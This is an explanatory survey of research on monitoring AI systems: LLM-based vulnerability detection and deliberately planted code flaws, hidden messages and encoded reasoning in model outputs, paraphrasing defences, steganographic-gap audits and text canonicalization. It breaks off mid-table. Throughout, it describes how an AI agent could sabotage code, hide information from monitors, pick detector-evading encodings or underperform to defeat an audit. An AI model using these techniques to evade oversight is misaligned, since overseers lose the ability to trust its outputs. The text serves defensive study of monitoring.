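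A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. To find one in practice, an analyst can search for a path by which a length supplied from outside the program reaches a memory operation without a size check.

Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025), in *LLMxCPG*, built a detector around such searches. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the code and writes a query for the graph.
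2. A program called Joern runs the query and returns suspicious paths.
3. Joern traces backwards from each path to collect the code that influences it. The result, called a slice, leaves out between 68% and 91% of the original code on average, depending on the dataset.
4. A second language model reads the slice and labels it vulnerable or safe.

The system was right 60% of the time on SVEN, a set of real security fixes it hadn't seen in training. The best of four older detectors was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

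The researchers then rewrote the slices in four ways. Removing comments had no effect, because slices don't contain any. The table gives recall for the other three.

| Change to the slice | FormAI (programs written by AI) | PrimeVul (real projects) | SVEN (real projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 45% | 95% |
| Rename parameters | 81% | 48% | 70% |
| Add code that never runs | 80% | 33% | 63% |
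| Move the body into a separate function | 80% | 68% | 87% |

Adding code that never runs hardly changed performance on FormAI, but on SVEN it reduced recall from 95% to 63%. Accuracy on SVEN rose slightly, from 60% to 62%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the harm. The published figures imply that the detector flagged about three-quarters of the safe slices before the change and about 38% after it. The added code made the detector less likely to flag a slice, whether or not it was vulnerable.

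Moving the body into a separate function had the opposite effect on PrimeVul. The detector caught 27 of the 40 vulnerable examples, up from 18, but its false alarms rose from 0 to 13.

These results are mainly about the second language model, which reads the slices, because the researchers changed the slices after using the graph to extract them. If they had changed the original programs instead, the backward tracing might have removed much of the unused code before it reached the second model. The changes might also have caused errors in the model that writes the queries. The experiment therefore doesn't show how robust the whole system is, but it does show that the second model still depended on form, even though the slices contained little irrelevant code.

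A search also finds only the kinds of flaw that a person or model thought to look for. Three security experts examined 25 cases in which the system had reached the wrong verdict, and in 40% of them the query targeted a different kind of flaw. Lekssays and colleagues add that design errors are hard to express as graph searches, because recognising one requires knowing what the program is supposed to do.

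### When the author means it

Most of this evidence concerns accidental vulnerabilities. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covered 227 studies published up to June 2025 and excluded work on detecting malware. None of the detector experiments described above used flaws planted to get past a reviewer. The newest models in them, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, date from late 2025 and were predicting outputs instead of looking for flaws. So none of the figures estimates how much sabotage a current model would catch.

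Recall on sabotage could be much lower. Labels based on security patches cover only flaws that somebody found and repaired, while successful sabotage is the kind that reviewers miss. Accidents also tend to repeat familiar mistakes, whereas a saboteur can choose a type of flaw that detectors often miss. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested did well on flaws such as missing size checks, which are often visible within a function, but worse on errors in permissions, where a reviewer has to know who is supposed to have access.

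A saboteur can also choose among equivalent ways of writing the same flaw, and needs only one that gets past the reviewer. Wu and colleagues survey research showing that deliberate rewriting can get flawed code past detectors. An accidental flaw, by contrast, is unrelated to the reviewer's weaknesses unless the author happens to share them, which is possible when the same AI model writes and reviews the code.

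Some sabotage would look correct to anyone who hadn't read the specification. Suppose the launch-page program used "today <= launch_date" instead of "today < launch_date". The page would stay hidden until the day after the launch date. The code contains no memory error or dangerous function, and it would be correct if the company had wanted that delay. However well reviewers understand the code, they can't recognise the flaw without knowing what the company wanted.

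A reviewer that sees only the code also can't tell whether the extra "=" was deliberate, because an honest slip and an act of sabotage can be the same program, character for character. Intent doesn't affect whether to block the change, since the flaw does the same damage either way, but it does affect what to do next. A slip needs a correction, while sabotage is a reason to re-examine everything else the agent has written. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's reasoning or a pattern of similar flaws across its work.

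Possible sabotage also gives reviewers a reason to be stricter about form. Code that never runs is usually clutter, and a busy reviewer may let it through. When the author is an AI agent that nobody fully trusts, the reviewer can send back anything more complicated than the task requires and ask for a plainer version. An honest agent can usually comply with little effort, and a saboteur has fewer places to hide a flaw. But a lot of code is complicated for good reasons, so a strict rule would also delay honest work.

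## Does paraphrasing remove hidden messages?

A reviewer who follows a program's code closely enough may find a planted flaw because it changes what the program does, but a hidden message may not change a text's meaning at all. The usual illustration is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons introduced in the 1980s. Two prisoners want to plan an escape but can communicate only through a warden, who reads every letter and will stop delivering them if anything looks suspicious. So the prisoners write about the weather and their families, using a code they agreed on in advance.

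Suppose that in their code "Dear" means tonight and "Hello" means tomorrow. A warden who understands every sentence of the letter still learns nothing about the escape, because the message lies in the choice between two greetings that mean the same thing. Each such choice carries one bit, so nine of them give 512 combinations, enough to specify any day of the year. The company's AI assistant could therefore give away the launch date in a note about delivery charges, and a semantic monitor would correctly find nothing wrong with the note's meaning.

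The warden can also rewrite each letter in his own words before he delivers it. If he opens every letter with "Hi", the prisoners can no longer use the greeting as a signal. Computer-security researchers call someone who does this an active warden. In AI oversight, this role is filled by a paraphraser, a model that rewords a text and should keep its meaning. The defender can use one without knowing what the code is or whether there is one.

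Paraphrasing removes a hidden message only if the rewritten text no longer reflects the choice that encoded it. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, discusses a code in which numbered lists mean one thing and bulleted lists another. Swapping the two kinds of list preserves the message for anyone who notices the swap, but always using bullets or choosing the list type at random removes it.

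### Three bits per kilobyte

In encoded reasoning, a model hides an intermediate result in its text, and the same model reads it back later. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, showed that a model could learn to do this. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to begin its answer with one of 18 bland opening sentences, each of which stood for a date that helped it guess the user's politics. Its answers then matched the user's views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. Opening sentences chosen at random gave no such advantage.

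To test paraphrasing as a defence, they built several codes of their own, hoping that these would be at least as good as anything a model might invent. A program hid a random message in a model's answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the message. If a message of n bits arrives intact with frequency f, their estimate of the hidden capacity is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

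For long messages this is roughly fn. For example, a 30-bit message that arrives intact 5% of the time counts as about 1.2 bits per answer.

Before paraphrasing, some of the codes carried several bits per answer without noticeably lowering the answers' quality. Afterwards, almost all of them carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Paraphrasing did little harm to maths reasoning, but on a varied set of instructions it reduced the models' scores from an automated judge by 8%.

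Three bits per kilobyte is probably too little for a model to do long calculations in secret. But a short secret, such as a launch date, would take only about three kilobytes at that rate, or some 500 words. The rate is also an average, and the 30-bit message in the example gets through whole one time in twenty. The experiments used models from 2023, so they are weak evidence of what a current model could hide.

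### Rewriting only what looks suspicious

Paraphrasing every response takes computation and changes a lot of text that has no hidden message. Paraphrasing only the responses that a detector flags reduces both problems but gives up some protection. *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) measured how much.

Researchers took 104 responses from two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and made three coded versions of each. The first hid a message of one to four bits in the choice of synonyms, the second hid about one bit in every token, and the third used invisible characters. Before any defence was applied, the decoder recovered every message in full. A simple filter removed the invisible characters every time.

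A small model, Gemma 2 2B, did the rewriting. The detector was a classifier that relied mostly on how predictable the wording was to two language models, Qwen2.5 3B and the same Gemma model. Dimgba and Williams ran it at a cautious threshold, meant to give a false positive rate of 1%, and at a more sensitive one that balanced missed messages against false alarms. Each figure in the table is out of 104.

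| What the defender rewrites | Synonym messages disrupted | Token-by-token messages disrupted | Clean responses altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 103 | 104 | 104 |
| Whatever the sensitive detector flags | 72 | 104 | 35 |
| Whatever the cautious detector flags | 1 | 51 | 1 |

The rewriter was the same in every row, so the loss of protection came entirely from the detector. At the cautious threshold, the detector flagged one response with a synonym message and one clean response, so it couldn't tell the two kinds apart. This is probably because replacing a few words with synonyms hardly changes how predictable a text is, whereas a code that influences every token leaves a much stronger trace. A better rewriter would not have helped, because the detector would not have passed it the other 103 messages.

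This was hard to see from the detector's overall score. With the filter for invisible characters included, the detector ranked a random coded response above a random clean one 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 99% for token-by-token messages alone and 73% for synonym messages.

The sensitive detector is a less reasonable compromise if hidden messages are rare. If one response in a thousand carried a synonym message, the detector would alter nearly 500 clean responses for every message it disrupted. Rewriting everything would alter about 1,000, so the detector roughly halves the unnecessary rewriting per disrupted message but lets three messages in ten through.

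It is unclear how much harm the rewriting does. In a follow-up with 48 responses, the sensitive setting altered 16 of the clean ones. These 16 averaged 0.96 on an automated scale where 1 means no difference in meaning, and the lowest scored 0.92. (The average over all 48 was 0.99, but that includes the 32 unaltered responses.) Such a score can miss a changed number or a dropped instruction, and the same model did both the rewriting and the scoring.

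The follow-up also simulated a sender who learned whether each message had arrived and could switch to another code if it hadn't. By the end, this sender delivered 19 hidden bits per round, compared with 10 for a sender who never switched. The gain came from only six of the 48 responses and was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Still, it shows how a detector that misses one kind of code can make that code more attractive to senders.

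Varying the rewrites at random, to make them harder for the sender to predict, gave no clear benefit. Synonym messages survived 10 of 312 randomised rewrites (3%), compared with 1 of 104 ordinary ones. Seven of the 104 messages survived at least one of three random attempts, so a sender who can repeat a message has a better chance than the single-attempt rate suggests.

### What a failed decoding proves

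Dimgba and Williams counted a message as disrupted if their decoder didn't recover the whole message, so part of a disrupted message could still have leaked. For example, if a rival learns that a launch is in March but not on which day, the message still counts as disrupted. Another receiver might also recover more from the same text, since the test used only one decoder for each code.

A decoder can also return bits that aren't evidence of a leak. After ordinary rewriting, the decoder for token-by-token messages returned some bits, but only 469 of the 946 that could be checked were correct, about what chance would give. After randomised rewriting, 1,067 of 1,968 were correct, or 54%. An excess that large would be very unlikely by chance if the bits were independent. But they came from repeated rewrites of the same responses, so Dimgba and Williams don't treat the excess as evidence of a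 leak.

Even if the excess is real, it is small. A bit that is correct with probability p, with errors falling at random, carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. For p = 0.54 this is about 0.005, so a receiver would need around 200 returned bits to learn one bit of the message.

Roger and Greenblatt's estimate has the same weakness. Their formula treats a message that doesn't arrive intact as completely scrambled, which makes the capacity look lower than it is. They got similar results with two other methods, which is somewhat reassuring. But all three estimates apply only to the codes and decoders that Roger and Greenblatt tested, and a proof that nothing leaked would have to cover every possible decoder.

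### Testing a model for encoded reasoning

Nobody has a known message to look for when a model may have developed its own code during training. Anthropic has used a test that avoids this problem by asking whether paraphrasing makes the reasoning less useful. Roger describes an early version, which used a preliminary version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

1. Collect 10,000 pieces of reasoning in which the model solved a maths problem correctly.
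2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them.
3. Train one copy of the base model, from before reinforcement learning, on the original reasoning and another copy on the paraphrases.
4. Compare how well the two copies solve new problems.

The second copy did almost as well as the first, though it should have done worse if the original reasoning depended on a code that paraphrasing destroys. Roger's figures imply a difference of about 1.4 percentage points, while training the model to answer without reasoning lowered performance by more than 50 points. A copy that learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering also did badly, so the reasoning did more than give the model extra time to compute.

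A more direct test would be to paraphrase each paragraph as the model writes it, before the model reads it back. Roger found that this confuses the model for reasons unrelated to hidden messages. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks cut its accuracy by 7%, even without paraphrasing.

The difference could also be small because the paraphraser left most of a code intact. Roger estimated that the paraphrases had probably broken at least a fifth of any link between form and hidden content. If so, hidden reasoning could account for at most about five times the observed difference, or 7 points. But Roger had estimated the fifth by looking at the paraphrases and had not measured it. The calculation also assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the amount of code removed, which Roger acknowledges may be too simple.

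Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that either outcome of the test is hard to interpret. If the two copies do equally well, the reasoning may have contained no code, a code may have survived the paraphrasing, or the base model may have failed to learn a code from the originals, so that neither copy benefited. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code, but it may instead have dropped ordinary steps of the argument or written in a style that is harder to learn from.

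One of Roger's published examples shows how paraphrasing can change the content. The model works out that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then writes "Actually, hang on" and checks its work. The paraphrase replaces those words with "This is wrong", although the answer is right. The copy trained on such paraphrases still did well, so such errors can't have mattered much for maths, but they could matter elsewhere.

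### A mild paraphraser and an aggressive one

Anwar and colleagues tested the assumption that paraphrasing removes hidden codes. They trained a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write summaries of loan applications that secretly indicated the applicant's nationality, and to accept or reject each application based on its summary. Nationality always determined the correct decision, while the financial details alone would give the right answer only about 70% of the time. With the code intact, the model was right in every case.

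They then had the original, untrained model paraphrase the summaries under two sets of instructions. The mild instructions, adapted from Roger's prompt, asked for a standard style with every detail kept. The aggressive instructions asked the model to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure. The table gives decision accuracy for four codes that used only form.

| What carried the code | No paraphrasing | Mild | Aggressive |
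|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 100% | 50% | 52% |

The mild paraphraser fully removed only one of the four codes. It failed on headings and lists partly because it was instructed to preserve the text's structure. A low score doesn't prove that the code is gone. In the third row, reversing every decision would turn 38% into 62%, so the aggressive paraphraser may have partly swapped the two words instead of removing the difference between them.

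Information carried by the content of a text can survive paraphrase, because a good paraphraser keeps the content.

The aggressive paraphraser removed more of the codes but also got some facts wrong. A language model that compared summaries with their paraphrases judged that the mild paraphraser had preserved the content in 97% of cases and the aggressive one in 84%. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. In another, "12 years" became "a decade and a half".

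These errors affected a model's loan decisions. Anwar and colleagues gave 2,000 summaries that contained no code to a separate model that had never seen a code. When the summaries were aggressively paraphrased, the model's accuracy on applications it should reject fell from 67% to 59%, while its accuracy on those it should accept rose from 71% to 74%. The paraphrases were vaguer about reasons to refuse a loan, such as high expenses. A developer who saw only the drop in overall accuracy, from 69% to 66%, might have mistaken it for evidence of encoded reasoning.

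The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but it doesn't measure how often. The researchers planted clear, simple codes through training. A code that emerged on its own during reinforcement learning might be weaker and easier to disrupt. It could also combine several features of the text, which might make it more durable.

### What the system cards report

Anwar and colleagues report that, as of April 2026, Anthropic was the only leading developer that had published a test meant to rule out encoded reasoning. Anthropic included the paraphrase-and-train test in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Its April card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on ruling out encoded content in the model's reasoning.

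Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists no section on encoded reasoning in its contents, though Anthropic may have run the test without giving it a section of its own. The card does report that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model would need some control of this kind to use a code deliberately, although having that control isn't the same as hiding a message. A test for encoded reasoning is therefore more useful now than it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even if its results need careful interpretation.

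### Who should do the paraphrasing?

A paraphraser that can read a hidden message might also pass it on. Roger and Greenblatt therefore recommend using a weaker model than the one that wrote the text, in the hope that it can't understand the message. In their maths experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo's paraphrases of GPT-4's reasoning kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo's own answers, because restating a good argument is easier than finding one.

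But a weak paraphraser can't safely change what it doesn't understand. In a program, the order of two function calls might carry a hidden bit, and only someone who knows the code well can tell whether swapping them would break anything. A paraphraser may also understand a text but be unable to write an alternative. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime number in a cryptographic program. The paraphraser may flag the number as a possible hidden message but have no way to find another suitable prime.

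Weak models sometimes fail at paraphrasing. Roger had great difficulty getting the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to paraphrase long texts, so he used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reader objected that Sonnet might have learned the same code as its successor. Roger thought this was very unlikely, but he agreed that the choice was not ideal and wanted to see results with other paraphrasers.

It may be safer to use a paraphraser from a different model family than the model that wrote the text. In research published by Anthropic, a model that liked owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to like owls too, but only when both shared the same base model. Text can therefore carry information that affects related models but not others. The effect arose through training, so it doesn't show that a related paraphraser would preserve a hidden message, but using an unrelated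 one is an easy precaution.

A stronger paraphraser may keep more of the content, but the loan experiment suggests that the amount of rewriting also matters, since the mild and aggressive versions used the same model and only the aggressive one did much damage. The defender could have a weaker, trusted model compare a strong paraphraser's output with the original. This could catch an expense that had changed from annual to monthly. The comparison could not show that the new text was free of hidden messages, because the strong paraphraser might have kept the old message or added a new one.

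Another option is to train the paraphraser. Anwar and colleagues trained a small one to turn coded reasoning about coin flips into text that a model without the code could use, and penalized it if the original model's answer changed. It learned to make most of the hidden information readable instead of destroying it, which would also help a monitor. This approach needs a task with known answers and access to the model that uses the code, and so far it has worked on a toy problem with a handful of codewords.

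For a friendly note to a customer, a weak paraphraser seems the better choice, because small changes of wording do little harm. In 2023, having GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase GPT-4 added about 5% to the price and about 50% to the time users waited. Contracts and programs are harder to paraphrase because a small change can alter what they do. For these, Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising the original model for text that is needlessly hard to paraphrase, such as an obscure example where a standard one would do. As the gap grows between the best models and the best paraphraser that people can trust, more text will be this hard to paraphrase.

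## Can hidden information be detected by who is able to use it?

Tests based on paraphrasing can't reliably show whether a text hides anything. Looking for odd wording, a more obvious approach, can produce both false positives and false negatives.

Text that hides a message can look normal. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026), models had to hide short messages in ordinary answers, in some cases by converting the message to binary. A program given the messages searched 400 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers for literal strings of zeros and ones and found none, yet Gemini could recover the message from 331 of the answers. Many answers encoded the digits in features such as whether each word had an odd or even number of letters.

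Odd text can also have a harmless cause. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that DeepSeek's R1 and some other models often mixed nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning, then gave a coherent answer. The research note *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports that when the R1 experiment was rerun with a different company hosting the model, the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No trace in the rerun scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of the original traces had scored above 7. Much of the strangeness apparently came from how the model was hosted.

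Training can make wording strange too. Reinforcement learning often rewards only a correct final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this allows a model's language to drift arbitrarily far from human language, because the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning is worded. The proof doesn't show how far models drift in practice, but in the paper's experiments models did drift, mainly when they had to learn reasoning they couldn't already do.

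Classical tests for steganography compare a suspect text with a known distribution of clean text. Nobody has such a distribution for a model's reasoning, because a developer would first have to know which traces are clean. Another model's traces are a poor substitute, since ordinary reasoning varies so much between models. Some codes also produce text statistically identical to clean text, so no such comparison can detect them.

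### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what a text enables its readers to do. An auditor gives the same text to a receiver that may know a code and to a trusted reader of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt a task with and without the text. If the text helps the receiver more, it contains useful information that the trusted reader can't extract.

The measure builds on the idea of usable information, from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In classical information theory, encrypting a message needn't destroy any of the information in it. Xu and colleagues count only what a given class of readers can extract, so encryption can reduce usable information and decryption can create it. They measure how much a text improves a reader's probability estimates. Anwar and colleagues allow any score, such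 as accuracy:

I = U(with the text) − U(without the text)

Here U is the best average score that any reader in the class can achieve. A report in French may be full of information, but someone who reads only English can't use any of it. I is never negative, because a reader can always ignore a text that doesn't help.

The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the trusted reader's:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

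("Sen" stands for Sentinel, the paper's name for the trusted reader.) Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

Suppose the company's AI assistant opens a customer note with "Dear" if the launch is in the first half of March and "Hello" if it is in the second. The auditor's task is to say which half. Without the note, a rival who knows the code and the trusted reader are each right 50% of the time. With the note, the rival is right every time and the trusted reader is still right 50% of the time. The gap is 50 percentage points, and the normalised gap is 1, its maximum.

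### Trying the measure on known codes

Current models have limited ability to hide their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues made the codes themselves, either by encrypting text or by training models to use a code. Their results show whether the measure responds correctly to a known code, but not how often codes arise on their own.

In one experiment, three copies of a small model learned to track a coin through a series of flips. The first reasoned in plain words. The second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Each copy could then serve as the receiver or the trusted reader.

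| Codewords the receiver uses | Codewords the trusted reader knows | Receiver's gain | Reader's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Four | Two | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Two | None | 0.50 | about 0.15 | 0.70 |
| None | None | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the gap is 0.52 − 0.37 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points of accuracy. The normalised gap is 1 − 0.37/0.52 ≈ 0.29, so the trusted reader missed about 29% of the benefit the receiver got from the text.

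The trusted reader lacked two codewords in both the second and third rows, but the gap was much larger in the third, probably because a reader can often work out the rest from context if they know "Sun" and "Moon", but not if they know neither. The number of unknown words would therefore poorly predict how much a reader will miss.

Another experiment varied the strength of the encoding. The receiver, a model with 14 billion parameters, always saw plain reasoning about school maths problems. The trusted reader saw the same reasoning with some words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The table gives the normalised gap for two trusted readers, one of which is the same model as the receiver.

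| Share of words encoded | Same model | Smaller model (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.02 | −0.32 |
| 25% | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap rose steadily with the encoding, but the smaller model's negative scores show a weakness in the measure. Without the reasoning, the smaller model solved only 15% of the problems, compared with the receiver's 32%. With plain reasoning, both solved more than 90%, so the smaller model gained more. With a quarter of the words encoded, its accuracy fell to 76%, well below the receiver's 90%, yet the gap was still slightly negative. The measure can therefore miss a real code when the reader starts from a low score, so an auditor should look at the accuracies as well as the gap.

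Giving the trusted reader more time to think reduced the gap. On the "Sun" and "Moon" traces, the researchers extended the reader's reasoning by adding the word "Wait". The reader then also stated the meaning of the codewords more often, which suggests that it was decoding the text and not just solving the problem from scratch.

The gap can also serve as a training target. The paraphraser that Anwar and colleagues trained cut the gap from 0.93 to 0.06 on the four-codeword traces. The trusted reader's gain rose from 0.04 to 0.48, while the receiver's stayed at 0.51. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the receiver's answers left the gap at 0.91.

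### A signal that anyone can read

A text can carry a signal that its writer never states but that other readers can still detect. Anwar and colleagues showed this with another version of their loan experiment, in which the model had to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Training penalised any mention of nationality but rewarded a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones.

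The untrained base model served as the trusted reader. When the task was to predict the loan decision from the summary, the receiver and the trusted reader were both right about 88% of the time. A gloomy summary suggests rejection to any capable reader, so this code was public and the gap wasn't positive. The normalised gap was −1.00. The published figures imply that the receiver started from 77% and the trusted reader from 66%, so the trusted reader gained twice as much.

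When the task was to name the applicant's nationality, the gap was zero because neither model could do it, with accuracies of 44% and 46%. The trained model had learned to write differently about the two groups but couldn't tell from a summary which group an applicant belonged to. A gap of zero can therefore mean that both models understood the signal or that neither did.

The planted loan codes, such as headings in capitals for one nationality, did produce gaps, with the receiver leading the trusted reader by 27 to 52 percentage points across six codes. The trusted reader was a model trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries, and it was right about 68% of the time on other ordinary summaries. Two of the codes were in the content of the summaries and survived paraphrasing almost completely.

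Some of those gaps probably overstate what was hidden. The heading code had a gap of 52 points because the unfamiliar style led the trusted reader to accept nearly everyone. When the reader first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%. One of the content codes presented an applicant's education and job favourably or unfavourably, much like the tone that the base model could read in the other experiment. The gap was still 28 points, perhaps because the trusted reader had learned to judge applications by their finances. Prompting the reader to consider tone might have closed some of that gap.

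### The choice of task

An audit can detect only information that bears on its task. In another Rot13 experiment, Anwar and colleagues added a sentence such as "I am in evaluation mode" to about half of the reasoning traces, to indicate that the model knew it was being tested. They then encoded the words in the traces but left the digits alone. With every word encoded, the traces improved the receiver's accuracy on the original questions by 26.6 points and the trusted reader's by 24.1, so there was almost no gap. When the task was to detect the added sentence, the receiver's accuracy improved by 37.1 points and the trusted reader's did not improve.

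Predicting the final answer may be a particularly weak test for hidden information. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models partial reasoning about competition maths problems and made them answer immediately. In 94.5% of cases, a model first got the answer right only when the reasoning had already stated it. Anwar and colleagues also had their readers answer immediately. An audit like this might find no gap between readers even if every step were in code, as long as the answer appeared in plain text at the end.

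An auditor can instead ask whether a text contains a code at all, which brings back the classical test as a special case. Suppose half of the texts are coded, and the receiver always knows which. Guessing is right half the time, so its gain is 1/2. The trusted reader's best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between coded and clean text. This distance is 0 if the two have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. The reader's gain is therefore TV/2, and the normalised gap is

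1 − (TV/2)/(1/2) = 1 − TV.

A code that no statistical test could find thus produces the largest possible gap. But to measure the gap, the auditor needs a receiver that reveals what it decodes and a set of correctly labeled texts.

No finite list of tasks can rule out hidden information. Anwar and colleagues prove that, for any such list, a text can hide an encrypted bit irrelevant to every task on it. The gap is then zero on each of those tasks but positive on a new task that requires the bit. A longer list still helps, because any information the audit misses must be useless for every task on the list. Some hidden content may be harmless, such as a watermark that identifies which company's model wrote a text.

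An audit can also miss hidden information when it lacks context. Suppose the meanings of "Dear" and "Hello" swap whenever a banner on a website is green instead of blue, and each colour is equally likely. Someone who knows the code but not the colour can't learn anything about the launch date from the greeting. An audit finds no gap unless it includes the banner, in which case it finds the full gap.

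### Finding a comparable reader

The trusted reader should match the receiver in everything except knowledge of the code. Otherwise, a gap between them may reflect only a difference in ability. Tailor and colleagues gave three models the same 158 texts and encoding rule. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. Gemini had written 153 of the texts, which may have given it an advantage. An audit with Gemini as receiver and Claude as trusted reader would have found a large gap, even though both had the rule.

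Much of that difference came from the instructions. On another 72 texts, all written by Gemini, Claude recovered 5 messages at first and 57 after it was told how to extract the hidden symbols. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 16 to 30. An auditor who doesn't know the code can't give such an explanation, so they may not be able to tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it lacked the right instructions.

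A more capable model isn't always a better reader either. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher and asked other models to recover a secret from the result. After training on 5,000 examples, the normalised gap was 0.10 with an ordinary GPT-4.1 as trusted reader and 0.65 with GPT-5. GPT-5 did worse partly because it often returned an empty response, possibly a result of its safety training. With 6,000 examples, GPT-5's gap reached 1.00, but the receiver's own gain had fallen from 87 points to 24, and the published figures fit a test on just 17 traces. A gap of 1 means that the trusted reader got nothing from the text, but the receiver may have got little too.

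Related models may understand each other's text better even when nothing is hidden. *CoT-X* (2025) found that a model's reasoning helped models from its own family more than models from other families. A trusted reader from the receiver's family would reduce false alarms of this kind, but it may also share a code that the developer wants to find. Sullivan and Koller found that models trained separately from the same starting model, on the same data, developed different ways of writing. Two copies could therefore show a gap in how well they use a text even when neither is hiding information.

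But ordinary reasoning often transfers well between models. Cheng and colleagues gave complete reasoning from three stronger models to four weaker ones. On average, the weaker models' accuracy came within 0.2 points of the stronger models' on competition maths and within 4 points on logic puzzles. For tasks like these, a large difference in accuracy when the weaker model has the full reasoning would be unusual enough to investigate.

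Anwar and colleagues recommend using several trusted readers of different abilities, since a gap that persists with the most capable reader is better evidence of a code. The auditor could also compare the same models on text written by a person, which shouldn't contain the receiver's code. If the gap appears there too, it probably reflects a difference in ability. The auditor could instead use human readers as the standard, so that the gap measures what people can't extract from a text. That information matters for oversight whether or not it was hidden on purpose.

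### When an audit is possible

The auditor must be able to capture a text and replay it to both readers. A developer can usually do this with its own model's reasoning, but an outside evaluator without access to that reasoning cannot.

It must also be safe to let the readers respond. Answering a maths question is harmless, but an agent that can send money or change files has to run in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions have no outside effects. If the sandbox leaves out something the code depends on, as with the banner, the audit will miss the code.

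The test can detect a hidden message only if the message affects the receiver's answers during the test. If the message tells the receiver to do something next month, the receiver's answers today may be no different from the trusted reader's. Monitoring the receiver's actions in real use might catch the effect later, but those actions may already have caused harm.

Finally, the test depends on the receiver showing what it can do. A model that detected the audit could underperform to close the gap with the trusted reader. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, because completely ignoring its own reasoning would look suspicious, and matching the trusted reader would require information about that reader's performance. Keeping the reader's identity secret should therefore help. This is plausible, but none of their experiments included a receiver that deliberately underperformed.

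## When does converting text or code to a standard form work?

The classifiers and audits described so far judge a text as it is. Canonicalization first converts the text to a standard form, as the date normaliser did when it turned "the twelfth of March" into a calendar date.

An ideal canonicalizer is a function c that gives two inputs the same output exactly when they are equivalent:

c(x) = c(y) if and only if x ~ y

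Here ~ means "is equivalent to, under the monitor's policy". A real canonicalizer may give different outputs for equivalent inputs, such as "12 March" and "12th of March", or the same output for inputs that aren't equivalent, as a date normalizer does if it drops the year. Avoiding only one of these failures is trivial. A program can avoid the first by replacing every input with a blank page, or the second by returning every input unchanged.

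Suppose a monitor converts an input x to a standard form c(x) and then applies a check f, so that its verdict is f(c(x)). If x and y are equivalent and c is ideal, f receives the same text for both. The label flip rate is then zero if f is deterministic, however crude f is.

Wrongly merging two messages is harder to repair than failing to merge them. If the canonicalizer c gives two equivalent messages different forms, a better check may still judge both correctly. But if c gives a leak and a harmless message the same form, no check on that form can judge both correctly. A canonicalizer that feeds a capable monitor should therefore keep messages separate when their equivalence is in doubt.

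### Characters

Unicode, the standard computers use to store text as numbers, often allows several ways to store the same visible text. For example, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent texts should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers variants that look different, such as ordinary digits and the wide digits of East Asian typesetting.

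The standard form NFC handles the first kind. To produce it, a program splits every character into its parts, puts the accents in a fixed order, then recombines what it can. NFKC does the same but also replaces the looser variants.

| Text | NFC | NFKC |
|---|---|---|
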